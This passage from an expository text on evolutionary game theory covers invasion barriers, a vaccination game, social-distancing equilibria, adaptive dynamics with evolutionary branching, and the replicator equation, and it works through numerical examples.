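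A uniform barrier against two mutants extends to any number k in the same way. Suppose x resists any two mutants as long as neither has a share above ε̄, and let k groups enter, each with a share of at most ε̄/k. Set one group aside and treat the others as a single mixed mutant. Both this mutant and the group set aside have shares below ε̄, so the residents lose less than the group set aside. Repeating this for each group shows that the residents lose less than every group. This argument requires x to be pure, because a mix of other strategies can then never equal x. Ghatak and colleagues prove that any strategy that resists several mutants has a uniform barrier of this kind.

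The barrier can still be much lower than the barriers against single mutants. In the earlier game with two types of mutant, neither type alone ever does better than the residents. But if 20% of the population belongs to one type, a rare user of the other loses 0.8 while a resident loses 1.

For games with two pure strategies, Ghatak and colleagues show that every pure ESS resists several mutants. They believed that this fails with three or more strategies but had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Their own condition makes a counterexample easy to construct. Let X be the resident strategy and P and Q the mutants:

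| | Against X | Against P | Against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost to P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost to Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against X, any mutant that ever plays Q loses more than the residents do. A mutant that mixes only X and P loses the same as the residents against X, but loses more against its own kind than the residents do. X is therefore a pure ESS. But if P enters at 1% and Q at 2%, the residents lose 0.02 and P-users only 0.01, because Q harms the residents but not P-users.

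P's advantage lasts only if Q keeps arriving. If the costs are negative logarithms of survival, Q falls from 2% to about 0.75% in one generation. P-users then outnumber Q-users, and the residents again have the lower cost.

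## A worked case from epidemics: vaccination and social distancing

A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child is playing a population game. The vaccine carries some risk, and the risk of going without it depends on how many other parents vaccinate. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) analyses this choice for childhood diseases such as measles and whooping cough. The cost in this game is a health risk that changes nonlinearly with the state of the population, so we need the general definition of an ESS instead of the tie-break for pairwise games.

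### The cost of each choice

A strategy is the probability P with which a parent vaccinates a newborn. The coverage p is the share of the population that has had the vaccine, which in the long run equals the average of everyone's P. Let r_v be the risk of harm from the vaccine and r_i the risk of harm to someone who catches the disease. Let π(p) be the chance that an unvaccinated person ever catches it when coverage is p. The model assumes that the vaccine protects completely, so the expected harm is P·r_v + (1−P)·π(p)·r_i. Dividing by r_i and writing r for r_v/r_i gives

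D(P,p) = rP + (1−P)π(p).

A cost of 1 is the harm from an infection that is sure to happen, and r is the relative risk of the vaccine. These are the risks parents perceive, as *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) explains, so a scare can raise r even if the vaccine hasn't changed.

The chance of infection depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If the disease persists at a steady level, each case leads to exactly one new case, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. Suppose births and deaths both occur at a rate μ. Unvaccinated newborns join the susceptible group at a rate μ(1−p), and susceptible people die of other causes at a rate μ/R0. Everyone else in the group eventually catches the disease. The fraction who escape it is therefore 1/(R0(1−p)), and

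π(p) = 1 − 1/(R0(1−p)).

The formula holds up to a coverage of 1 − 1/R0, the elimination threshold. Above it the disease dies out and π is zero. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes Bauch and Earn's π as the lifetime chance of infection once the disease has settled at its long-run level. The model ignores the time the disease takes to settle after a change in coverage, which could be years.

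### Finding the strategy that resists invasion

Take R0 = 5 and r = 0.5. The elimination threshold is 80%, and without any vaccination an unvaccinated person has an 80% chance of infection. Suppose the residents vaccinate with probability 0.3. Then π(0.3) = 0.714, and the costs to a resident and to a rare mutant with P = 0.9 are

D(0.3,0.3) = 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.65

D(0.9,0.3) = 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.714 = 0.52.

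The mutant strategy invades. As it spreads, coverage rises and the unvaccinated become safer. When mutants make up half the population, coverage is 60%, π is 0.5, and both strategies cost 0.5.

Genetic inheritance is a poor explanation for such an invasion. If infection killed one person in a thousand, the logarithm of survival would be about 0.00013 higher for mutants than for residents each generation, so the ratio of mutants to residents would take more than 5,000 generations to double. The game better describes people who change their minds or copy those who seem to be doing better.

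To find the ESS we compare any two strategies at the same coverage:

D(y,p) − D(x,p) = (y−x)(r − π(p)).

If π(p) is above r, whoever vaccinates more has the lower cost, and if it is below r, whoever vaccinates less does. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (2025) calls π(p) − r the incentive function. An equilibrium in which some people vaccinate and others do not requires it to be zero, which gives

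p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1−r)) = 0.6.

*Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* (2022) gives the same result in unscaled costs, where r is the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection.

Every mutant ties with residents that use P = 0.6, so the outcome depends on how mutants change the coverage. Because π falls as coverage rises, mutants who vaccinate more than the residents push coverage above 60% and π below 0.5, where vaccinating more is a disadvantage. Mutants who vaccinate less push coverage below 60% and π above 0.5, where vaccinating less is a disadvantage. This holds for every share of mutants, so the residents' strategy is an ESS whose uniform invasion barrier is the whole population.

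| Mutant strategy | Mutants' share | Coverage | Cost to a resident | Cost to a mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.9 | 10% | 63% | 0.484 | 0.496 |
| P = 0.9 | 50% | 75% | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| P = 0 | 10% | 54% | 0.526 | 0.565 |
| P = 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.586 | 0.714 |

In the first two rows, the mutants have a lower cost than the 0.5 that everyone bore before they arrived. Their cost is still higher than the residents', because the extra protection the mutants provide helps the residents more than it helps the mutants.

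### When the perceived risk changes

If r is at least π(0), vaccinating is never worthwhile for an individual and the equilibrium coverage is zero, as *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (2019) notes. For any smaller r, the formula gives the equilibrium.

| Relative risk r | Equilibrium coverage, R0 = 5 | Equilibrium coverage, R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
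| 0 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Bauch and Earn conclude that a rise in perceived risk will tend to reduce vaccination more for diseases that cause more secondary infections. In the table, this holds for a scare that stops vaccination altogether, because coverage starts higher for the more infectious disease. A milder scare reduces coverage more for the less infectious disease. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, equilibrium coverage falls by 18 percentage points when R0 is 5 but by only 6 when R0 is 15.

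They also conclude that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if the perceived risk falls a long way. This may be because the incentive to vaccinate weakens as coverage rises. If R0 is 5 and r has returned to 0.5, the incentive is 0.3 when nobody vaccinates, 0.1 at 50% coverage and only 0.01 at 59%, so the last part of the recovery depends on a very weak incentive.

The stability argument treats r as constant. If vaccination looks safer as more people get vaccinated, r also falls with coverage and may fall faster than π. If it does, vaccinating becomes more attractive as it spreads. *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* finds that when perceived risk and the choice to vaccinate change together, a population can have two stable states for some values of the costs and R0.

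### The least costly population

When everyone uses the same strategy, the average cost at a coverage below 80% is

D(p,p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

Above 80% nobody catches the disease, and the average cost is only the cost of vaccination, 0.5p. The average cost is therefore lowest at the elimination threshold.

| Coverage | Cost to a vaccinated person | Cost to an unvaccinated person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
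| 0% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.65 |
| 60% (the ESS) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If everyone vaccinates with probability 0.8, each person bears a cost of 0.4, but a rare mutant who never vaccinates bears none. Non-vaccinators therefore invade, and they keep their advantage until they make up a quarter of the population. Coverage is then 60%, and everyone's cost is 0.5. Universal vaccination would also cost each person 0.5, so people are no better off on average at the ESS.

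The same conflict arises whenever the vaccine carries any perceived risk. At the elimination threshold, an unvaccinated person's probability of infection, π, is zero, so a person who declines the vaccine avoids its perceived risk, r, without risking infection. Bauch and Earn therefore warn that self-interest might prevent the eradication of a disease.

Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result in *Evolutionary Vaccination Games with premature vaccines to combat ongoing deadly pandemic*. Their model is more elaborate: recovered people can catch the disease again, and the perceived cost of vaccination falls as more people get vaccinated. They consider people who follow the crowd, people who lose interest once many others are vaccinated, and people who respond to the level of infection. Some of these responses eradicate the disease, but unless it would have died out without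 a vaccine, no response that eradicates it is stable against mutants who vaccinate with a fixed probability. In their model, a more plentiful supply of vaccine leads to more infection at the stable state, because people see less risk in waiting when they expect another chance to vaccinate soon.

Data on flu vaccination fit this picture loosely. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) reports that about half of Americans do not get a yearly flu vaccine, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for everyone aged six months or older. The paper cites an earlier study that found this pattern consistent with a vaccination game. The match is weak evidence for the game, since inconvenience and forgetfulness would also keep coverage down.

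A group that acts together has a reason to vaccinate more than the ESS requires. In *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, Balabanova and Duong (2024) let a share ε of the population change strategy at the same time, and look for the strategy at which no small change lowers the group's own cost. With the formula for π used here, that strategy is P = 0.6 + 0.4ε, up to the elimination threshold of 0.8. A lone individual has no effect on coverage and stays at 0.6, while a group of half the population or more would choose 0.8.

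But a group can lower its own cost and still fail to invade. If a tenth of the population moves from 0.6 to 0.64, the group's cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4982, but the cost for those who stay at 0.6 falls slightly further, to 0.4980. People who copy the strategy with the lowest cost would therefore copy those who stayed at 0.6.

Similar conflicts occur without any disease. *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (Bernhard, Grognard and colleagues, 2010) models animals that live for one season and divide their time between feeding on a shared resource and laying eggs. The cooperative schedule, which produces the most eggs for the whole population, includes a period of part-time feeding that spares some of the resource for later. A rare mutant that feeds all the time during that period has more energy for eggs and a negligible effect on the resource, so it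 invades. The schedule that no mutant can invade conserves less of the resource. According to Bernhard and colleagues, this schedule drives the consumers extinct over many seasons, whereas the cooperative one can allow them to persist.

### From a population model to an individual's cost

In the vaccination game, each person chooses once and the disease is at a steady level. During an outbreak, the risk changes from day to day, and people can adjust their behaviour in response. In 2011 Reluga and Galvani described a general method for deriving an individual's cost in such cases.

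We first model the whole population, with its average behaviour as an input, and solve the model for the level of infection over time. We then follow one person through the same states, such as susceptible and infected. The person's chance of moving from one state to another depends on their own behaviour and on the level of infection already calculated. Finally, we assign a cost to each state and each move, and add up the costs weighted by their probabilities to get D(individual's behaviour, population's behaviour). One person has no measurable effect on a large population, so we do not have to recalculate the epidemic for each individual strategy.

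In the vaccination game's population model, with R0 = 5 and no vaccination, a susceptible person's rate of infection is four times their rate of death from other causes. The chance that infection comes first is therefore 4/(4+1) = 0.8, which agrees with π(0). At 60% coverage the two rates are equal, so the chance is one half.

Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, applied this approach to people who can spend money or accept inconvenience to reduce their contact with others. Infected people in this model recover and become immune. In the calculations, distancing helped individuals most when R0 was around 2, and without a vaccine or other intervention it never saved them more than 30% of the cost of infection. Reluga conjectured, but did not prove, that each of these games has only one equilibrium of the kind calculated.

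### The social distancing game

*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) proves that the equilibrium is unique in a simpler case. In an SI model, everyone is either susceptible or infected, and infection is permanent. The epidemic starts with a share I₀ of the population infected and ends at a known time T, when a perfect vaccine arrives. A susceptible person spends on distancing at a rate c(t), which multiplies their risk of infection by 1 − mc. Spending at rate 1/m therefore gives complete protection.

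If we measure cost in units of the harm from infection and choose a suitable unit of time, the cost to a person who uses c in a population that uses c̄ is

D(c,c̄) = ∫₀ᵀ [c + (1−mc)I] s dt.

Here I(t) is the infected share of the population and s(t) is the chance that this person is still susceptible. (If anyone spends more than 1/m, the factor 1 − mc stays at zero.) The two change according to

I′ = (1−mc̄)I(1−I) and s′ = −(1−mc)Is.

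The population's behaviour determines I, and the individual's own behaviour then determines s, as in Reluga and Galvani's method.

Olson and Reluga call c* an ESS if it meets two conditions. The first is the Nash condition:

c* minimises D(c,c*) over all individual strategies c.

The second they call the invasion potential condition:

c* maximises D(c*,c̄) − D(c̄,c̄) over all population strategies c̄.

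The difference in the second condition is zero when c̄ = c*, so the condition requires D(c*,c̄) ≤ D(c̄,c̄) for every c̄. This means that a rare user of c* must do at least as well as the residents, whatever strategy they use.

The invasion potential condition applies to every alternative strategy y, while the tie-break, D(y,y) > D(x,y), applies only to mutants y that tie with the resident x, so an ESS can fail the invasion potential condition. For example, Stag is an ESS in the original Stag Hunt but fails the condition, because a lone stag hunter loses more than the hare hunters around it.

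The invasion potential condition is weaker in another respect, because it allows equality. The even mixture in Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal gains and losses meets both of Olson and Reluga's conditions as stated, although it is only neutrally stable. Their theorem still holds because it proves both inequalities in strict form. The vaccination ESS also meets the second condition strictly, since P = 0.6 costs less than the average at every coverage other than 60%.

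### When to start distancing

Olson and Reluga first limit people to strategies that wait and then distance completely until the vaccine arrives. Such a strategy is a single number x, the length of time spent distancing. They prove that this restricted game always has exactly one equilibrium, x*. If x* lies strictly between 0 and T, it satisfies

I(T−x*) = 1/(m−x*).

In their example, T = 6, m = 6 and 2% of the population is infected at the start. The equilibrium is to distance for the last 2.87 units of time, beginning when about 32% of people are infected. An initially susceptible person then has an expected cost of 0.637. Their formulas also give the costs needed to test this strategy against three others:

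| Alternative y | D(y,x*) | D(x*,y) | D(y,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never distance | 0.722 | 0.637 | 0.889 |
| Distance for the last 4 units | 0.704 | 0.601 | 0.704 |
| Distance throughout | 1 | 0.510 | 1 |

Every entry in the first column is above 0.637, so none of these mutants invades. Every entry in the second column is below the third-column entry beside it, so rare users of x* would invade each of the alternative populations. Olson and Reluga prove both inequalities for every y other than x*, which makes x* an ESS among these strategies.

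The last column also shows that none of the alternatives would be better for the whole population. Olson and Reluga prove that x* always has the lowest cost when everyone uses it, so the distancing game has none of the free-riding found in the vaccination game. At the vaccination ESS, 40% of people are unvaccinated and would benefit if others vaccinated more. In the distancing game, everyone still susceptible starts distancing at the same moment and is then completely protected, so a person about to start gains almost nothing if the rest of the population starts slightly earlier. This result probably depends on perfect protection, since people who still faced some risk while distancing would benefit from lower infection around them.

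Distancing is worth little if the vaccine comes very soon, because few people would have caught the disease before then, or very late, because the cost of distancing adds up. Olson and Reluga give the example of a community where an infection costs $1,000 and complete protection costs $10 a week. Distancing substantially reduces that community's total cost only if the vaccine arrives within 100 weeks.

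### When a strategy is a function of time

People could also distance partially, or stop and start again. Olson and Reluga prove that when all such schedules are allowed, exactly one Nash equilibrium remains a best response at every later moment. In that equilibrium, people again wait and then distance completely.

To see why, let F be the expected remaining cost to someone who is still susceptible. Infection costs 1, but an infected person no longer has to bear F, so the net harm is 1 − F. Complete protection saves I(1−F) per unit of time and costs 1/m, so it is worthwhile when I(1−F) exceeds 1/m. In the example, distancing starts when I is 0.319 and F is 0.478, where the saving and the cost are both one sixth. Olson and Reluga show that I(1−F) rises throughout the epidemic, so people switch at most once. They also show that a lower starting value of I(1−F) always corresponds to a longer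 wait for the vaccine, so each waiting time has one starting value and one equilibrium.

Olson and Reluga could not check the invasion potential condition over all these schedules. The Nash condition holds the population's behaviour fixed, so there is a single infection curve, and we can find an individual's best response by working backwards from the end. In the invasion potential condition, the population's behaviour varies, and each schedule c̄ produces a different infection curve. This changes the cost to the c*-user and to the residents, and the residents' cost also depends directly on what they spend. A schedule can differ at every moment, so no finite list of numbers can describe all the possible schedules. Olson and Reluga point to earlier work by Reluga and Li in which the analysis was very difficult even with two numbers per strategy.

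The usual definition of an ESS is weaker, and c* appears to meet it. At the equilibrium, a person is indifferent between distancing and not distancing only at the instant of the switch. Any schedule that differs from c* for some length of time therefore costs strictly more against c*. Since there are no ties and costs are continuous, this is enough to satisfy the definition. It remains unproved that a single invasion barrier works against all schedules, or that rare users of c* could invade every other population.

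## Strategies that vary continuously: resisting invasion and being able to invade

In the simplest distancing game, a strategy was a number, the length of time spent distancing. Body height and the date a bird returns from migration are also numbers, and a mutant usually differs only slightly from its parents. A population can therefore change in small steps, as one mutant after another replaces the residents. These steps may never lead to a particular strategy, even if it would resist every mutant once the whole population used it.

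For traits like these, we can write invasion fitness as

s(y,x) = D(x,x) − D(y,x),

the amount by which a rare y-user's cost falls below the residents'. Strategy y invades x if s(y,x) is positive, and s(x,x) is always zero.

Brännström and colleagues work through a model of migratory birds that compete for a fixed number of nesting territories. Birds that arrive early are more likely to win a territory, but those that arrive on the best date for feeding their young raise the most offspring. Competitive ability falls exponentially with arrival date, at rate a per day, and breeding success follows a bell curve of width σ around the best date. A mutant invades if its competitive ability multiplied by its breeding success exceeds the same product for the residents. This product peaks aσ² days before the best date. If ability falls by about 5% a day and σ is 10 days, the birds evolve to arrive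 five days early, and those with territories raise 12% fewer young than they would if they arrived on the best date.

The residents' arrival date changes every mutant's prospects by the same factor, so the same date is best whatever the residents do. Selection moves the population towards that date, no mutant invades once the population reaches it, and birds that use it can invade a population with any other date. When the best choice depends on what the residents do, a strategy can have some of these three properties without having them all.

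### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot has the resident strategy on the horizontal axis and the mutant strategy on the vertical axis, and marks a plus wherever the mutant invades. The table is a coarse version of this plot for the cost D(y,x) = y²/2 + xy.

| | Resident −2 | Resident −1 | Resident 0 | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant 2 | + | + | − | − | 0 |
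| Mutant 1 | + | + | − | 0 | + |
| Mutant 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Mutant −1 | + | 0 | − | + | + |
| Mutant −2 | 0 | − | − | + | + |

Each column shows which mutants can invade one resident. The column for residents at 0 has no plus, so none of these mutants can invade a resident at 0. The row for mutants at 0 has a plus in every other column, so a mutant at 0 can invade all the other residents shown.

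If mutations are small, only the cells next to the diagonal of zeros matter. For residents at 1 or 2, the plus is just below the diagonal, so mutants with slightly lower values invade. For residents at −1 or −2, the plus is just above the diagonal, so mutants with slightly higher values invade. Selection therefore moves the population towards 0 from both sides.

The plot also shows which pairs of strategies can coexist, such as 1 and −1, each of which invades the other. To find all such pairs, we reflect the plot across the diagonal and look for places where two pluses overlap.

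Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, call a strategy "evolutionarily singular" if s(y,x), as a function of y, has zero slope at y = x. Slightly larger or smaller mutants then have no first-order advantage. On a full plot, singular strategies lie where a second line of zeros crosses the diagonal. Geritz and colleagues show that, leaving aside borderline cases, the plot can have eight patterns near such a point.

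### Three tests of a candidate

All eight patterns occur for the cost

D(y,x) = αy²/2 + βxy,

with 0 as the candidate strategy. If α is positive, straying from 0 is costly in itself. If β is positive, it is also costly to stray in the same direction as everyone else, and if β is negative, it pays to do so. Near a singular strategy, any smooth cost function has approximately this form, apart from terms that are the same for mutants and residents. The invasion fitness is

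s(y,x) = (x−y)[α(x+y)/2 + βx].

*Can neighbours invade 0?* Against residents at 0, a mutant's invasion fitness is −αy²/2, so 0 resists if α > 0.

Strategy 0 is convergence stable, meaning that selection moves nearby populations towards it, if α+β > 0. The slope of s(y,x) in y at y = x is −(α+β)x. When α+β > 0, this slope is negative for x > 0 and positive for x < 0, so small mutations towards 0 succeed.

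A mutant at 0 among residents at a neighbouring strategy x has invasion fitness (α/2+β)x². If α/2+β > 0, the mutant invades, so 0 is a neighbourhood invader strategy.

A single formula connects the three tests. If a share ε of the population uses y and the rest use 0, the average choice is εy, and a y-user's cost exceeds a 0-user's by (α/2+βε)y². The sign of this difference gives the first test when y-users are very rare, the second when they are half the population, and the third when nearly everyone uses y. A strategy that passes the first and third tests must therefore pass the second. Cressman and Apaloo report a theorem that, for smooth payoffs in general, a singular strategy passes the first two tests exactly when it does better than average in every population where at least half use it and the rest use strategies close to it.

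Eshel and Motro in 1981, and Eshel in 1983, pointed out that selection need not lead to an ESS. Eshel called a strategy that passes the first two tests "continuously stable". Christiansen (1991), in *On Conditions for Evolutionary Stability for a Continuously Varying Character*, called the second test alone "convergence stability", and Apaloo introduced the neighbourhood invader strategy in 1997. Olson and Reluga's invasion potential condition applies the third test to every alternative, near or far. Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997), in *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, showed that when mutations are small and the strategy is a single number, a strategy is stable in the long run exactly when it is continuously stable.

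Geritz and colleagues add a fourth test, whether two strategies near the candidate can invade each other. For this cost function, they can if β > 0. The table shows the results of the three main tests for four pairs of values. The plot above uses the first pair.

| α, β | Does 0 resist its neighbours? | Does selection lead to 0? | Can 0 invade its neighbours? | Mutants that invade residents at 1 |
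|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Between −3 and 1 |
| 1, −0.75 | Yes | Yes | No | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| 1, −2 | Yes | No | No | Between 1 and 3 |
| −1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Below 1 or above 3 |

### Stable strategies that cannot invade

With α = 1 and β = −0.75, residents at 1 have a cost of −0.25. A mutant at 0 has a higher cost, 0, so it can't invade. A mutant at 0.75 has a cost of −0.28, the lowest any mutant can have among these residents, so it invades. The best mutant is always at 0.75 times the residents' value. If the best mutant replaces the residents each time, the population moves from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and is at 0.056 after ten replacements.

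Only mutants between x/2 and x can invade residents at x, so no successful mutant reaches 0 or passes it. Geritz and colleagues describe this as an approach from one side by an endless series of shrinking steps. Getting closer to 0 therefore requires smaller and smaller mutations. If a typical mutation changes the trait by 0.1, few of the mutants that arise among residents at 0.01 will fall between 0.005 and 0.01.

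These costs are a quarter of those in Milchtaich's example in which each individual chooses a number, so the uniform barrier is again two thirds.

With α = 1 and β = −2, the uniform invasion barrier is one quarter, so a population at 0 resists any mutant that makes up less than a quarter of it. The barrier does not protect against a slight shift of the whole population, however. A population at 0.01 never reaches 0, because only mutants between 0.01 and 0.03 can invade it. The best of these is at 0.02, and if the best mutant takes over each time, seven replacements bring the population to 1.28. Moving away from 0 raises an individual's cost, but moving in the same direction as the others lowers it by more.

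*Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game* (Iqbal and Abbott, 2026) found the same combination in a game that two players win by making matching choices. In the quantum version, each player acts on one of a pair of entangled particles, and a measurement of both decides whether the choices match. If we count actions with identical payoffs as one strategy, the strategies correspond to points on a sphere. The angle γ measures entanglement, from 0° (none) to 90° (maximum).

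For any positive γ, Iqbal and Abbott's candidate strategy, a point on the sphere's equator, has a uniform barrier of at least sin(γ)/2 against all mutants, including randomising ones. At full entanglement this bound is half the population. However, the candidate cannot invade some populations arbitrarily close to it. If everyone moves from the candidate towards one of the poles by the same small angle, a rare user of the candidate strategy does worse than the residents, however small the angle is.

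The quadratic formula explains both results. For small movements towards a pole, and in suitable units, the cost has α = sin(γ) and β = −1. The first test requires sin(γ) > 0, which holds, and the third requires sin(γ)/2 − 1 > 0, which never holds. Mutants at a share ε have an extra cost proportional to sin(γ)/2 − ε, which reaches zero at the barrier. Unless entanglement is complete, α+β is also negative, so small mutations in this direction carry the population further away.

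The game is special. It has no ESS if actions with identical payoffs count as separate strategies, for the same reason that Hawk-Dove has none when hawks come in two identical colours. Iqbal and Abbott also show that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can stop the candidate from being an equilibrium.

### Evolutionary branching

With α = −1 and β = 2, selection moves the population towards 0, but every other strategy can invade a population that uses 0. Suppose residents at 0.1 meet a mutant at 0. Each can invade the other, and they settle at 75% mutants and 25% residents. A mutant at 0.05 then has a higher cost than either and dies out, while a mutant at −0.1 has a lower cost and invades. The types at −0.1 and 0.1 end up as half of the population each, with a cost of −0.005. The type at 0 disappears because its cost is still 0.

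The same thing happens with each later mutant outside the pair, and the two types move further apart. Geritz and colleagues call this process evolutionary branching. If the trait can only range from −1 to 1, half the population ends up at each extreme, where everyone's cost is −0.5 and every strategy in between has a higher cost. If one extreme becomes more common, the average shifts towards it. This gives the other extreme the advantage, so the population returns to an even split.

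*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) gives the general conditions for branching: the slope of invasion fitness is zero at the candidate, nearby mutants on both sides can invade it, and selection leads toward it. In the limit of extremely small and rare mutations, the population approaches the candidate but does not reach it in finite time. With mutations of ordinary size, the population only has to come close for branching to begin. In the example, this can happen as soon as a single mutation can take the trait from x to below x/3.

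Competition for food gives β a plausible source. Cressman and Apaloo discuss a standard model in which the environment supports the most individuals at an intermediate value of some trait, such as body size, and individuals compete most strongly with others like themselves. Let k be the width of the bell curve for how many individuals the environment can support, and c the width of the bell curve for competition. Near the best-supplied size, the cost then has

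α = 1/k² − 1/c² and β = 1/c².

The sum α+β is 1/k², which is positive, so selection always leads to the best-supplied size. If c is less than k, α is negative and the population splits there, because mutants of other sizes gain more from reduced competition than they lose from having less food. With k = 2 and c = 1, a rare mutant that differs from the residents by 0.5 has 3% less support but meets 12% less competition, so it invades. The two branches can split again. According to Cressman and Apaloo, repeated branching in the unrestricted version of this model eventually leads to a continuous, bell-shaped spread of sizes.

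All this assumes that each offspring resembles a single parent. In a sexual population, matings between the two branches keep producing intermediate offspring. Brännström and colleagues note that a model by Dieckmann and Doebeli still produces a split if individuals are picky enough about their mates, but biologists dispute how often natural populations meet that condition.

Branching cannot happen when the trait is the probability of playing one of two pure strategies. Day and Taylor (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, prove that resisting invasion and convergence stability are equivalent in games where a mixed strategy's cost is the weighted average of its pure strategies' costs. This averaging makes α zero in the quadratic formula, so every mutant ties with residents at 0. The tie-break, convergence stability and the ability to invade then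 all require β > 0. In Conitzer's version of Hawk-Dove, β is 2 if we measure each strategy by how far its probability of playing Hawk is from one half.

### When invasion means replacement

The stepwise picture assumes that each successful mutant replaces the residents. Doves among hawks do not, but for small mutations away from a singular strategy the assumption is usually sound. With the quadratic cost, mutants at a share ε have an advantage over the residents of

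s(y,x) − εβ(x−y)².

Halving the size of a small mutation roughly halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter. If the mutation is small enough, the second term can't cancel the first, so the mutants keep their advantage until the residents are gone.

Near a singular strategy the first term is also small. With α = −1 and β = 2 again, and mutations of size 0.1, mutants at 0.9 among residents at 1 start with an advantage of 0.105 and still have 0.085 when they have almost taken over. Mutants at 0 among residents at 0.1 start with an advantage of only 0.015, which disappears when they reach 75% of the population.

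In *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, Geritz (2005) proves a general version for populations whose size can change. If strategies are single numbers and x is not singular, every sufficiently similar mutant that invades x replaces it. The closer x is to a singular strategy, the more similar the mutant has to be. The proof assumes that individuals of each type are alike, with no differences in age or stage, that their effects on the environment add up, and that the residents are at a population size to which they return after a small disturbance.

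Near the singular strategy, Geritz's second theorem applies, provided the term corresponding to β is not zero. The signs of s(y,x) and s(x,y) together then determine the outcome, as in a game with two strategies: one type takes over, the two settle at a single stable mixture, or either can take over, depending on which side of a single tipping point the population starts. Similar types have nearly the same effect on their surroundings, so the total population stays close to its old level throughout, which rules out more complicated outcomes.

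When the strategies are less alike, the two signs may not predict the outcome. A mutant may invade residents that could not invade it in return, yet coexist with them. In another case, which biologists call "the resident strikes back", the mutants' arrival shifts the residents to a second stable population size, at which the mutants die out. *Stochastic dynamics for adaptation and evolution of microorganisms* (2016) finds that when individuals can transfer traits to one another, an invader may fail to take over even if the other type cannot invade it.

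Geritz's theorems also do not apply where the residents' stable population size is about to cease to exist. In a model by Gyllenberg and Parvinen, successive invasions bring the population to such a point, and the next mutant drives it extinct.

The value s(y,x) may be a poor guide if mutants depend on one another. Goto and Plotkin (2026), in *When to retire*, model groups in which people hunt and have children, then retire to teach younger hunters. Groups with different retirement rates compete for space, but each shares food and teachers only among its own members. Hunters learn more when there are more teachers, so a small group gains little from retiring earlier, and its growth depends on its absolute size. A whole range of retirement rates resists invasion, and a minority whose rate differs only slightly from the residents' generally cannot invade. Small mutations therefore cannot establish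 teaching in this model. Teaching can become established only if a large enough group adopts a clearly different retirement rate all at once, which Goto and Plotkin think is possible when the rate is a social norm.

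## Whether the population returns to the resident strategy over time

The definition of an ESS compares costs at one moment. Just after a few mutants arrive, the residents have the lower cost, so the mutants' share should start to shrink. But the mix of strategies can change in other ways at the same time, which changes the costs. To find out whether the population returns to its earlier state, we need a rule for how each strategy's share changes over time.

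### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker provided the standard rule. Each individual uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and the number of users of each strategy grows or declines exponentially at a rate that depends on its current cost. Let x_i be the share using pure strategy i, and D(i,x) its cost in the population x. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i [D(x,x) − D(i,x)].

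This is the replicator equation. D(x,x) is the average cost in the population, so a strategy's share grows when its cost is below average and shrinks when it is above. The equation is the continuous-time version of the earlier rule for the ratio of mutants to residents. Under it, the logarithm of x_i/x_j changes at the rate D(j,x) − D(i,x).

In the Hawk-Dove game, where a dove loses 2 + 2h and a hawk loses 5h when hawks make up a share h of the population, the equation becomes

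dh/dt = h(1−h)(2−3h).

As before, the share of hawks settles at two thirds. It also stays constant at 0 and at 1, because a strategy that nobody uses produces no offspring, but neither state is stable because each type can invade the other. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of the field, gives the general rule that any stable rest point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium.

"Stable" can mean two things here. A state is Lyapunov stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it.

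### Why an ESS attracts nearby populations

Let x* be an ESS. We can measure how far a population x is from it with the relative entropy

H(x) = Σ x*_i log(x*_i/x_i),

where the sum covers the strategies that x* uses. Since log z is never more than z − 1, H is never negative, and it is zero only when x = x*. It becomes infinite if x lacks a strategy that x* uses.

To see how H changes, we differentiate it and substitute the replicator equation:

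dH/dt = −Σ x*_i (dx_i/dt)/x_i = −Σ x*_i [D(x,x) − D(i,x)] = D(x*,x) − D(x,x).

An ESS x* is locally superior, meaning that it has a lower cost than the population average in every nearby population other than x* itself. The right-hand side is therefore negative, and H falls.

A population that starts close enough to x* cannot leave the region where this holds. For a small enough number k, every population with H below k lies inside the region, and H can only fall from there, so the population stays inside. H also cannot level off above zero, because at any fixed distance from x* it falls at some minimum rate. The population therefore converges to x*, so the ESS is asymptotically stable.

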